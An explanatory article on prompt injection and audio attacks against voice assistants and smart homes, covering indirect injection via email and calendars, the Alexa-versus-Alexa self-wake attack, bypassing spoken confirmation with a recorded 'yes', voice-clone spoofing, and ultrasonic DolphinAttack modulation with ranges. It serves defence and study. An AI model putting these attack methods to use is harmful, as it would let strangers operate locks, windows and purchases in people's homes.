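# Prompt injection against voice assistants and smart-home AI

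## How a spoken or written instruction becomes an action in the home

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini or Apple's Siri, is software that answers or acts on spoken or typed requests. In a smart home, the assistant also has permission to operate devices such as lights, locks, the boiler and perhaps a motorized window. Prompt injection means placing text, sound or images in the input of the AI model behind an assistant so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. An attacker who succeeds can open the window without breaking into its controller, the home network or the owner's account, because the assistant itself sends the command through its usual channel and with its usual permission.

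This differs from ordinary device hacking, and the difference comes from the route that a request takes.

### From microphone to motor

To ask a smart speaker to open the window, a person first says the wake word, a phrase such as "Alexa" that makes the assistant start treating sound as a request. A small detector in the speaker continuously compares incoming sound with that phrase. When they match, the speaker passes what follows ("open the window") to the speech recogniser, which turns sound into text. How much of this happens inside the speaker varies by product. AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, describes speech processing on the newest Echo speakers' own chips, supported by a large cloud system.

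The assistant then identifies the action in the text and matches the object named there to an entry in the household's list of devices, which may include three windows. It then produces a tool call, which is a structured instruction to other software. In this case, the tool call is an "open" command with the living-room window as its target.

The tool call goes to the window manufacturer's cloud service. The owner linked that service to the assistant on the day of installation, which created a stored credential that lets the assistant act on the owner's account without a password each time. The service forwards the command over an encrypted connection to the controller in the window frame, which turns the motor. Some homes use a local hub instead of the manufacturer's cloud, but the steps follow much the same order.

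Each machine in the chain checks the one before it. The controller checks that the message came from its manufacturer's service, and the service checks the assistant's credential. But the recogniser produces the same text, "open the window", whether the owner, a guest or a television says it. Some assistants recognise familiar voices, mostly to fetch the right person's calendar or playlist, but a voice match can't verify text that arrives by email.

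### Fixed lists and language models

Older assistants interpreted requests by matching them to intents. An intent is an action that a developer defined in advance, with blanks to fill in. "Open the window", "window open, please" and a few dozen other phrasings all led to one intent, with "window" in the blank for the device. If a sentence fit no intent, the assistant apologized. This made the assistants rigid, but it also limited the effect of a stray sentence. If a user asked for the day's appointments and one was titled "open the window", the assistant read the title aloud without acting on it.

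Newer assistants use a large language model (LLM), a model trained to continue text, to interpret requests and choose actions. The model's input, called its context, contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the user's request and any data the assistant has fetched to answer it. The model then produces a reply or a tool call. Saying "It's stuffy in here" may now be enough to make the assistant open the window. If the fetched data includes a calendar appointment, the appointment's title is in the same context as the user's request.

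By late 2026 all three large consumer assistants had moved to this design, though not in every home or country. Amazon (2025, updated July 2026) says that Alexa+ is built on LLMs. They work through "experts", which are groups of systems and instructions that each handle one type of task, such as controlling lights or booking a table. Alexa+ is available to everyone in the United States and Canada, and eight more countries have early access. In a companion post, Amazon explains that LLMs do not natively operate outside services, so its engineers built a layer that lets the models call those services and chain several calls together. Amazon also acknowledges there that language models can be unpredictable, which it considers unacceptable when they control devices in a home.

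Gemini for Home, which is still in early access, replaces Google Assistant on speakers and displays. Google presents the change as a move away from "simple commands". According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household has to opt in, and the switch then applies to everyone in the home.

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June as an entirely new version of Siri and released it on 14 September. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* reports that Apple built the underlying models with technology from Google's Gemini, and that they can use an index of the user's mail, calendar and messages and a "toolbox" of actions in apps. Gizmodo describes the first release as an English-only beta in which users can give Siri access to their calendar and email. Apple's *macOS 27* adds that Siri AI would not ship in the European Union with the new iPhone and iPad software. Homes will therefore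 contain a mix of the old and new designs for some time, and an attack on one may not work on the other.

### Where the term comes from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, to translate a sentence that told it to ignore the translation request and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that it was a security flaw, because companies were already building products by appending a customer's text to their own instructions. A Twitter user had already written of a "prompt-injection attack" in May 2022, the same month that Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection".

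All of this was direct prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies the input himself. The victim is usually the company whose instructions he overrides.

In indirect prompt injection, the more worrying kind for a household, a third party puts instructions in data that the assistant reads for its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed that an attacker with no access to someone's assistant could plant instructions where the assistant was likely to find them. For instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and hidden text on that page changed the chatbot's behaviour. An attacker can wait for such a page to turn up in a search or send the text directly, for example by email. Researchers have since used a calendar invitation to operate a Google smart home. In these cases the user has only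 made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.

### Why the model has no reliable mark for an instruction

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and vulnerable software inserts them into its own query. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the structure of the query separately from the values, so the database engine never treats a value as a command.

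Willison wanted GPT-3 to have one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had both slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers label which text comes from the user and which comes from an email, but the labels are tokens too. They matter only because training has made the model more likely to follow instructions under one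 label than under another, which is no guarantee. No separate component prevents the model from treating an email as an order.

An experiment by Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, lets one put rough numbers on this. A common precaution is to wrap outside text in brackets and tell the model to obey nothing inside them. An attacker who knows about the brackets can type a closing one, and the rest of his text then appears to stand outside. Wang and colleagues therefore picked the markers at random for each request from a list of *n* pairs. If the attacker knows the list, his chance of success is

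P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

where the first term is a lucky guess and *p* is the average chance that the injection works even though the guess was wrong. With 100 pairs and *p* at 5%, P comes to 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and *p* at 1%, it is about 1.1%.

A longer list shrinks the first term to almost zero, but P can never fall below *p*. For a properly parameterised database query, the equivalent of *p* is zero. For the four models in the test, it was above zero, and between 1.83% (GPT-3.5) and 8.17% (Llama 3) of the attacks succeeded. Those are old models doing a summarising task, with no devices to control, so the percentages should not be applied to Alexa+, but the *p* in the formula still applies.

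*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares LLMs to the telephone network of the 1960s, when hackers made free calls by whistling a particular tone into the receiver. The trick worked because voices and switching commands shared a line, and it stopped working when the industry moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Schneier doubs that engineers can separate data from commands in LLMs soon, because LLMs are useful precisely because data influences their behaviour.

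One of Amazon's examples supports his point. A parent forwards emails from school to Alexa+ and then says, "Add all early dismissals to my calendar." The emails have to influence the tool calls because they contain the dates. If one email also contains a sentence asking for a window to be opened, only the meaning of that sentence distinguishes it from the rest, and the model has to judge that meaning. Schneier expects that somebody will eventually separate the two paths, while David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody ever will. Neither has a proof, and their disagreement makes no practical difference for a product on sale today.

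### Two ways to open the same window

An attacker who targets the device itself needs a network path to the controller and a way past its login. In 2016, the Mirai malware got into hundreds of thousands of devices by guessing their passwords. It scanned the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers with an open remote login. On each one it tried ten pairs of username and password, picked at random from a built-in list of about sixty, most of them factory defaults. Its operators used the infected devices to flood other people's servers with traffic, and in October 2016 one such flood made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for much of a day. The same login on a window controller would have let them operate the motor. If the password is strong, an attacker can sometimes use a flaw in the firmware, the software built into the device, instead.

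An attacker who goes through the assistant only needs to get text into the model's context or play a sound within range of the microphone.

| | Taking over the window controller | Getting the assistant to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A network path to the device, plus a default password or a firmware flaw | A route for text or sound: an email address, a web page, a loudspeaker near the microphone |
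| What the device's log shows | A login from a strange address or an unknown process, if the device keeps a log | An ordinary command from the linked assistant |
| Whether encryption helps | Against forged or intercepted traffic, yes; against someone who has the password, no | No: the command travels inside the encrypted connection |
| Whether a firmware update helps | Yes, if it closes the flaw or removes the default password | No: the controller did what it should |
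| What needs repair | The device, or its replacement if the maker has stopped supporting it | The assistant: what it reads, which tools it can call and when it must ask first |

An investigator would start with the logs. In the Mirai case, the evidence is on the device, though perhaps not for long, because the malware lived in working memory and a restart erased it. If the owner did not change the password, the next scan could reinfect the device within minutes.

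In the assistant's case, the window's log is misleading because it records a valid command at a time when the user may well have been talking to the assistant. The evidence is in the model's input just before it made the tool call, if someone kept a record of it. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output along with every tool call. He singles out failed calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Home owners cannot do this logging themselves and depend on what the assistant's maker stores and chooses to display.

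Different people are also responsible for the repairs. An owner can change a password, and product-security law in some countries now forbids makers from shipping devices with shared default passwords. An owner who finds the malicious email can delete it or disconnect the window from the assistant. The maker has to fix the flaw in how the assistant treats the next email.

### The confused deputy

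Programmers call software in the assistant's position a "confused deputy", a term much older than LLMs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

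The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did and used its right on his behalf. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. Hardy argued that this happened because the compiler drew authority from both its operators and its user and had no way to keep the two separate.

A home assistant has the household's authority to operate a connected window because the owner linked the account. It also processes words from people who have no authority over the window. The assistant's tool call carries the household's credential but does not record whose words prompted it.

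Hardy could repair his compiler with a capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer hands over a key to his own output file and the compiler uses that key to write the output, so he can't overwrite the billing file by naming it. David C argues that an LLM is a harder case, an "inherently confusable" deputy, because the mix-up happens inside the model's reading of its context, where there is no key to check. He advises assuming that anyone who can get text in front of the model may end up with the same access to its tools as the model has. For a home, that means asking whether it would be tolerable for the sender of any email to operate each device. It probably would be for a lamp, but not for a ground-floor window.

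### Sound that nobody meant as a request

Audio injection, which means making an assistant act on speech or sound that its user did not produce, predates LLM-based assistants. A television advertisement set off viewers' Xbox consoles in 2014, and researchers later gave commands by ultrasound that nobody in the room could hear. Those systems matched commands to intents without an LLM, so they had no context into which an attacker could insert text.

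These attacks worked because the assistants did not check who was speaking. The sound was a real instruction and arrived through the usual channel, but it came from the wrong source. Strictly speaking, these attacks were therefore not prompt injections, in which a system treats data as an instruction. In principle, a spoken PIN or a reliable voice check could prevent them, though people may find these a nuisance.

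The same broadcast played to Alexa+ does put an attacker's words into a model's context, so it also counts as direct prompt injection there. The weakness is still that the assistant doesn't check who is speaking. Indirect injection by sound begins when the user gives the assistant a recording to process, such as a voicemail to summarise. Some newer assistants use an audio-language model, which takes in sound without a separate transcript, and the caller's words become part of its context just as an email's would. A voice check might stop the television broadcast, but it would let the voicemail through because the owner did ask for the summary.

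## Speech that did not come from the user

The simplest audio injection is ordinary speech that everyone in the room can hear. The attacker plays a sentence that begins with the wake word through a loudspeaker near the assistant, possibly one that belongs to someone else.

### The Burger King advertisement

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor said he had too little time to explain the Whopper's ingredients, then asked, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers within earshot and some Android phones responded by reading out the start of the Whopper's Wikipedia article. According to *Watching Burger King’s Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017), Burger King had recently replaced that text with advertising copy. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and pranksters soon added rat and toenail clippings to the ingredients,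 which a few owners then heard from their speakers.

In 2017, the assistant only read the article aloud. An LLM-based assistant would also have the article in its context, so anyone who edited the page could attempt an indirect prompt injection in every home the advertisement reached.

Google had no part in Burger King's campaign. It stopped the activations less than three hours after the debut, according to NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*. The speaker still lit up at the actor's words but no longer read out the article, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. A person in the room who asked about the Whopper still got an answer. PYMNTS's *Google Home Activated By Burger King Ad* cites The Verge's explanation that Google had probably blocked the ad's sound clip rather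 than the question.

Burger King got around the block the same evening by airing slightly different versions of the advertisement, and the speakers responded again. Price, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, called the campaign "malware disguised as TV ads". The request was harmless, but the actor could just as easily have told Google Home to switch lights on or off.

### Recognising a known recording

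Amazon was working on the same problem before it sold its first Echo. Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?* cites a September 2014 Amazon patent on "audible command filtering", which describes how to stop a popular broadcast from waking many devices at once. Besides annoying customers, such a broadcast could overload Amazon's servers with millions of simultaneous requests.

The technique relies on acoustic fingerprints, which are summaries of recordings, detailed enough to tell one recording from another and small enough for a device to store and compare quickly. Amazon used fingerprints for its Super Bowl advertisement in February 2018, in which actors said "Alexa" at least ten times in 90 seconds. According to Engadget's *Alexa will stay calm during Amazon's Super Bowl ad* (2018), Amazon sends out the fingerprints of such advertisements in advance. When the incoming sound matches one,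 the Echo ignores the request.

Amazon can't do this for a broadcast it doesn't know about. Instead, its cloud service builds a fingerprint once similar sound starts to arrive from many homes, and uses it to stop further devices from responding. *Alexa Super Bowl Ad Didn’t Wake Up Your Echo* quotes Amazon's admission that this is not perfect, and Fortune (2018) gives the company's figure of 80 to 90% of devices stopped. At that rate, if an unexpected broadcast reached a million Echos, 100,000 to 200,000 of them would still respond.

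Fortune also recounts a test by a hobbyist known as Asphyhackr, who suspected that Amazon marked its advertisements by weakening a band of high frequencies. He recorded the word "Alexa", weakened the same band and played the result next to his Echo, which did not wake. Amazon mentions only fingerprints in its explanation. Even if Amazon used such marking, it would depend on the advertiser's cooperation, which Burger King did not give.

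An audio fingerprint can identify only a specific recording. It works best against a recording that many people hear, because Amazon or Google can then obtain a copy or collect one from the first devices to respond. If an attacker plays a new sentence in one house, the company has no copy to match it against.

### Alexa versus Alexa

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an attacker can make an Amazon Echo play recorded commands through its own loudspeaker, with no need for a television or other second loudspeaker. The Echo's microphone picked up the sound, and Alexa carried out the commands as if the owner had spoken them. An ordinary text-to-speech service was enough to produce the recordings.

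The attacker has to control what the Echo plays, and the researchers found two ways to do this. In one, someone briefly in the house, such as a guest or a repairer, pairs a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth by speaking to the Echo. Pairing requires no PIN and took the researchers 25 seconds on average. The phone can reconnect days later without pairing again, as long as it is within range.

The other way works from a distance. The attacker publishes a skill (Amazon's name for a third-party voice app) that tunes the Echo to an internet radio station he runs. He can change the broadcast at any time and send commands to every Echo tuned in. But he first has to get people to open the skill, and at the time Amazon allowed radio skills only in the United States. The researchers, who worked in Britain and Italy, took their measurements over Bluetooth, so there is less evidence for the radio route.

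Both routes depend on an Echo continuing to play music after it detects the wake word. It only lowers the volume so that it can pick up the user's request, so the rest of the recorded command keeps playing. An attacker can't use a sound clip inside an ordinary skill because the clip pauses at the wake word, which cuts the command off.

The lower volume still protected the owner to some extent. Short requests usually got through, but none of the synthetic voices could make the Echo dial a full phone number. The researchers then found a flaw that they named Full Volume. After one particular command over Bluetooth, the Echo no longer turned the sound down for the remainder of the stream. This doubled the recognition rate on average, and with its help they measured the following results on accounts of their own:

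| Action | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Switching off a light | 14 of 15 |
| Calling a chosen phone number | 11 of 15 |
| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5, one of them the wrong item |
| Adding, moving or deleting calendar events | 8 of 9 |

Alexa asks for confirmation for some of these actions. The attacker gets around this by adding a recorded "yes" a few seconds after the command, so spoken confirmation doesn't protect the user if the assistant accepts it from anyone.

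The 99% success rate in the paper's abstract applies to an Echo with objects close around it, which reflect the sound back to the microphone. In other positions the average was above 50%. Ten of the 18 Echo owners who answered the researchers' survey kept their device in a cluttered spot, so the conditions for the higher rate are common. Esposito and colleagues also warn that an attacker could unlock a front door or turn the heating up very high. Those are reasonable inferences from what Alexa can control, but the only household devices in their tests were lights in one researcher's home.

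#### What people in the house noticed

The researchers also tried the attack in three households that already owned an Echo. They replaced each household's device with their own and told the residents only that they were running usability tests. In all three homes they paired a phone without anyone noticing. They then went outside, reconnected and issued commands, in two cases from eight metres away with two walls in between.

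The attack's main weakness was that people could hear it. Everyone in the same room heard the command, and so did nearly everyone in the next room. One resident behind a closed door thought somebody was talking outside the window. Nobody in a more distant room could make out a command or the reply. An attacker would therefore wait until the household was out or asleep. The Echo would probably be listening then, because 16 of the 18 survey respondents rarely or never switched off the microphone.

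Hearing something odd did not lead people to suspect an attack either. The Echo announces aloud when a phone reconnects. Half of the residents understood that a device had connected, but none of them suspected anything malicious. One asked Alexa what had happened, but its answers didn't reveal the connection. Three households are far too few to show how often an attack would go unnoticed, though the residents' reactions are plausible for people used to odd replies from a smart speaker.

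#### What Amazon fixed

The researchers reported their findings in January 2021 to Amazon, which rated them medium severity. None of the flaws had been fixed by that November, but fixes were planned for December. In March 2022, Amazon told Threatpost that it had fixed a "remote self-wake issue" in which long silences played a part. The silences refer to another of the researchers' discoveries, that a malicious skill could add so many pauses to its reply that it stayed open for more than an hour and received whatever the owner said next. Amazon added that it monitors published skills and blocks or deactivates those that behave this way.

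In its statement, Amazon did not mention Bluetooth or claim that an Echo now ignores commands from its own loudspeaker. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo security loophole exploited to make them hack themselves* reported that Amazon had fixed the major issues, but HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* reported that an attacker close enough to pair by Bluetooth, or to use another loudspeaker nearby, could still issue commands after the patch. HotHardware's more cautious account seems safer to rely on, since Amazon's statement covers only skills.

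### Filtering out the device's own output

To defend against attackers who play commands through an Echo's own loudspeaker, Esposito and colleagues suggest also running a wake-word detector on the audio the device is about to play. If the detector finds "Alexa" in that audio, the device ignores the wake word when the microphone picks it up a moment later.

A second method checks the direction of a sound, which a device with several microphones can estimate by comparing what each one picks up. A person's voice should come from one direction, whereas sound from the device's own loudspeaker appears to come from several. The Echo Dot in the experiments had four microphones and may already have used a similar method, but the researchers could not confirm this. If it did, the method did not prevent the attack.

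Neither method helps when the command comes from a television or a phone left on the sofa. A strict filter may also discard the owner's "Alexa" along with a podcast's if both are spoken at the same moment.

During the experiments, some of the synthetic voices stopped working after many repetitions in a short time. The researchers believed they had run into a defence against replayed recordings. Small changes to the pitch or a pause of a few minutes got past it. Burger King had defeated Google's block in much the same way.

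### Matching the voice

Checking who is speaking seems the obvious remedy, and many households already have the technology. The user first records sample phrases, and the system builds a model from features of the voice. It later calculates the same features from an incoming request and measures how similar they are to the model. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the system accepts the speaker if the similarity is above a preset threshold.

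In many systems each voice becomes a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), accept if s ≥ θ

Here *a* comes from the incoming request, *b* from the stored model, and θ is the threshold. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A high threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects an owner with a cold. A low one accepts the owner every time but may also accept his brother, whose voice is similar.

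Google describes Voice Match, its speaker-recognition feature, as a way to tell people apart and personalise responses. Without a match, Google treats the speaker as a guest and withholds "personal results" such as the calendar. This rule alone does not stop a guest from switching on a lamp, and most households would not want it to. At the time of the Echo experiments, Amazon did not use its voice training to restrict any actions. Esposito and colleagues attribute this to the number of known ways to trick such systems.

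Requiring a voice match for sensitive actions would stop the Burger King actor, whose voice resembles that of very few viewers. It would do less against someone targeting a particular household. Google warns that a similar voice might get access to personal results, and it has acknowledged that a recording of the user could too, according to GearBrain's *Google Home smart speaker*. A recording limits the attacker to sentences the owner has spoken near a microphone, but with voice-cloning software, the attacker can type any sentence and have it spoken in the owner's voice.

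*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a strong speaker verification model that wrongly accepted only 0.01% of human impostors, yet clones from all three voice-cloning systems in the study passed at high rates. The clones' similarity to the real speaker averaged above 0.55, compared with a typical score of 0.6 to 0.8 for two genuine recordings of the same person. The low error rate did not predict this result because it was measured on people whose voices naturally differed from the speaker's, whereas cloning software aims to reproduce the features that the model compares.

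An attacker needs little recorded speech to clone a voice. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) cloned each participant's voice from four amounts of reference speech, the smallest being a single sentence, and all the clones scored above 0.70 on another verification model. Both studies used research models rather than the voice matching in Alexa or Google's speakers, so they don't show how often a clone would succeed against those products. They do suggest that voice matching that rarely confuses real people may not stop a determined attacker.

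Esposito and colleagues suggest training the voice check to tell commands spoken by a person from those played through a loudspeaker. The training set would contain human commands, synthetic commands and replayed recordings, all captured with a microphone array like the Echo's. A loudspeaker directly under the microphones would play the synthetic and replayed commands, with the device in several positions. The researchers' own success rates varied so much between an open table and a crowded shelf that a system trained in only one position could well fail in another.

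Price considered voice recognition as a remedy for the Burger King problem but objected on privacy grounds, because it would give companies another way to identify individuals. Users also cannot change their voice after a leak, as they could a PIN.

### Testing for live speech

Liveness detection checks whether a sound came from a human mouth or a loudspeaker, without identifying the speaker. In principle, one such test can detect the television, the Echo's own output and the cloned voice, since all three reach the microphone through a loudspeaker.

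Esposito and colleagues describe a method that detects loudspeaker playback by its low-frequency components, which electronic speakers produce and the human voice does not. Another method detects the airflow from a speaking mouth, but it needs a sensor that the Echo Dot lacks. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) presents a test that uses the microphone array already in a smart speaker, so the manufacturer would not need to add hardware. The paper also cites an earlier proposal that uses sonar.

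Attackers can adapt to tests for live speech. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) covers attacks on the detectors, including recordings altered to pass as live speech. These tests also accept anyone who is actually speaking, such as a visitor or a stranger shouting through the letterbox. They would reject an owner who depends on a speech synthesiser to talk unless the manufacturer made an exception, and an attacker could then try to imitate the speech it allowed.

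### Leaving the judgement to the model

People can usually tell, without any special sensor, that an actor on television isn't talking to them. Newer models take in video and sound as well as text, so an agent could in theory tell this from the scene too. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can.

The researchers wrote 19 scenarios, and two members of the team acted them out in a home setting with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In two scenarios, the agent sees a still picture and only has to say whether a room is occupied. The other 17 are video clips, each paired with a possible action such as turning off a light or calling a contact, and the agent must choose whether to execute the action, block it or ask the user.

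In 14 of the 17 clips, the right choice is not to act. Seven show people talking to each other or to themselves, and three contain television speech or on-screen text that resembles a command. Another three show something harmless that looks like a medical emergency, such as a yoga pose that resembles a fall, and in one the people present want different things. The other three clips call for action because two contain clear commands and one shows a real fall.

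The benchmark, PromptShield-Home, has two main measures:

- unsafe-execution rate = no-action clips on which the agent acts ÷ all no-action clips (14)
- safe-completion rate = action clips on which the agent acts ÷ all action clips (3)

A good agent has a low first rate and a high second rate. Blocking and asking both count as not acting. The researchers also report plain accuracy, which is not enough on its own because an agent that always refuses is right on all 14 no-action clips and wrong on only the other three, for a score of 14/17, or 82.4%.

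| Agent | Unsafe executions (of 14) | Genuine actions completed (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Rule-based baseline | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model, three versions | 0 or 1 | 0 | 5.9–17.6% |
| Several specialised roles | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
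| Arbitration between two models | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The rule-based baseline represents older detectors that react to a wake word, a body position or a phrase on a screen. It acted on all 17 clips because each one contained such a trigger. The single-model agents completed none of the three genuine actions. Every agent that used a model, including those that combined several, missed the real fall.

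When transcripts were added, the vision model's unsafe executions rose to four of 14, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to transcription errors. Another reason may be that even a perfect transcript does not show that the words came from a television. The audio-visual model received the sound directly and mostly responded by asking the user. One version asked about all 17 clips. It did nothing unsafe, but its accuracy was only 5.9% because asking counted as correct on just one clip. When the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds, the audio-visual model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips, so its questions seem to reflect unstable decisions more than caution.

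The agent with several specialised roles had the highest accuracy of any agent that used a model, but it did so by blocking everything, as a program with no model would have done. Giving the vision model more video frames did not help with the missed actions either, and at 64 frames or more the model carried out an unsafe action on a clip it had previously handled correctly.

The paper's most hopeful figure, 94.1%, assumes a perfect router that always chooses correctly between the rule-based baseline and the vision model. The researchers did not build one, and they call the figure an upper bound. Even as an upper bound, it is not very informative. A perfect router could score 100% by choosing between "always act" and "always refuse", because one of the two is right for every clip. Making that choice is the hard part, and it is what the benchmark was meant to test.

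The test is so small that a single clip changes the unsafe-execution rate by seven percentage points and the safe-completion rate by 33. An agent that got half of all genuine commands right would still fail all three in the test about one time in eight. The researchers also went through the clips and noted what a conventional detector would do, rather than running the rule-based baseline. Its perfect record on the three genuine actions therefore assumes that the detector misses nothing, though real detectors would miss some. The models were open and of modest size, with about 30 billion parameters for the vision model and 7 billion for the audio-visual one, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that Amazon and Google run in their data centres.

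## Commands sent by ultrasound and by laser

An attacker who plays spoken commands through a loudspeaker has to wait until nobody is near enough to hear them. Since 2017, researchers have found two ways to send a command silently. One uses ultrasound, which is above about 20 kHz and too high for people to hear. The other uses a laser aimed at the assistant's microphone. In both cases, the microphone produces the same kind of electrical signal as it would for speech, and the speech recogniser turns that signal into text.

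### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that ultrasound can carry commands to a voice assistant. A low-pass filter behind the microphone should remove frequencies above about 20 kHz, and a recogniser built for human speech would find no words in tones that high. The attack got past both obstacles because the microphone slightly distorts the sound before it reaches the filter.

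The attacker starts with a recording of a spoken command. Its sound wave is m(t), a value that changes with time t. The attacker uses m(t) to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of a radio wave. The sound that leaves the loudspeaker is

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(ωt)

Here cos(ωt) is the steady tone, or carrier, and ω sets its frequency. All the frequencies in s(t) lie close to the carrier's, so people hear nothing.

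The output of a perfect microphone would be proportional to s(t). The output of a real one also contains a squared term, usually a small one:

output = A s(t) + B s(t)²

A and B are constants that depend on the microphone. Because cos²(ωt) equals ½ + ½ cos(2ωt), the square works out as

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² cos(2ωt)

and the first part of this expands to

½(1 + m(t))² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)²

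The middle term, m(t), is the spoken command, back at audible frequencies. The filter removes everything near the carrier frequency and near twice that frequency but lets m(t) through as it would any speech. The constant ½ makes no sound. The last term, ½m(t)², distorts the command, but only slightly if m(t) is small. If m(t) peaks at 0.2, for example, the distortion is at most a tenth as strong as the command.

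*Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) describes a similar attack and gives a simpler example with two pure tones. If a loudspeaker plays 25 kHz and 30 kHz tones together, the microphone also records a tone at the difference, 5 kHz, even though that tone was not present in the air.

### What DolphinAttack achieved

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 16 types of device and seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa, and it worked on nearly all of them. They used inaudible commands to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switch a phone to airplane mode, play music on an Amazon Echo and change the navigation in an Audi. The Echo also recognised a command to open the back door. Success in that test meant that the recognised text matched the command, so the result doesn't show that a door opened.

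The longest range was 1.75 metres, to an iPhone 4s, and the Echo responded from 1.65 metres. The results depended heavily on the microphone hardware, even among iPhones running Siri. Once Siri was active, an iPhone 6s accepted commands only from within 4 centimetres. An iPhone 6 Plus accepted only the wake word, from 2 centimetres away.

These distances come from a laboratory set-up with a signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker pointed straight at the microphone. A smartphone with less than $3 of added parts (a small amplifier, a transducer and a battery) had a range of 27 centimetres. Noise also reduced the success rate. With simulated street noise, an Apple Watch still recognised the wake word in 90% of attempts but the airplane-mode command in only 30%, because a longer sentence has more words that the recogniser can get wrong.

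Song and Mittal did somewhat better with a stereo amplifier and a tweeter. An Echo two metres away accepted 40 of 50 commands, and an Android phone three metres away accepted all 50.

### Longer ranges

More power extends the range, but not by much. When Song and Mittal increased the power to their loudspeaker about 2.6 times, the range to the Echo grew 1.6 times, from 1.45 to 2.39 metres. This is close to the square root of the increase in power, so doubling the range takes roughly four times the power. At high power, the attacker's loudspeaker distorts the signal the same way the microphone does, so people nearby can hear the command.

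LipRead, which Roy and colleagues presented in 2018, reduced this leakage by splitting the command into narrow frequency bands and playing them through 61 loudspeakers. It had a range of 7.62 metres. A later version of DolphinAttack reached 19.8 metres with 40 loudspeakers, though only against an iPhone X. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) point out that both systems also needed a signal generator and an external power supply, which would be hard to hide in a public place.

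The MetaAttack system fits in a travel bag and runs on batteries. A 3D-printed structure in front of its 12 loudspeakers has a central hole with a spiral channel around it. Audible sound that takes the two paths emerges out of step and largely cancels, while the ultrasound becomes stronger. Without the structure, the same loudspeakers reached only 2.72 metres on average.

| System | Reported range | Equipment |
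|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack (2017) | 1.75 m (iPhone 4s), 1.65 m (Echo) | Signal generator, amplifier, one ultrasonic loudspeaker |
| LipRead (2018) | 7.62 m | 61 loudspeakers, signal generator, external power supply |
| Long-range DolphinAttack | 19.8 m (iPhone X), 10 m (iPhone SE) | 40 loudspeakers, signal generator, external power supply |
| MetaAttack (2025) | 8.85 m on average over 12 devices | 12 loudspeakers, batteries, 3D-printed structure |

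At 8.85 metres, MetaAttack's average success rate was 76%. Ning and colleagues also asked 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 to listen for leakage in a quiet room, and a few heard faint sounds within half a metre of the device. Most of the tests used a command to send a text message, so the figures are limited evidence of how well the attack controls smart-home devices. Walls, closed windows and curtains weaken ultrasound too much for MetaAttack to work reliably through them.

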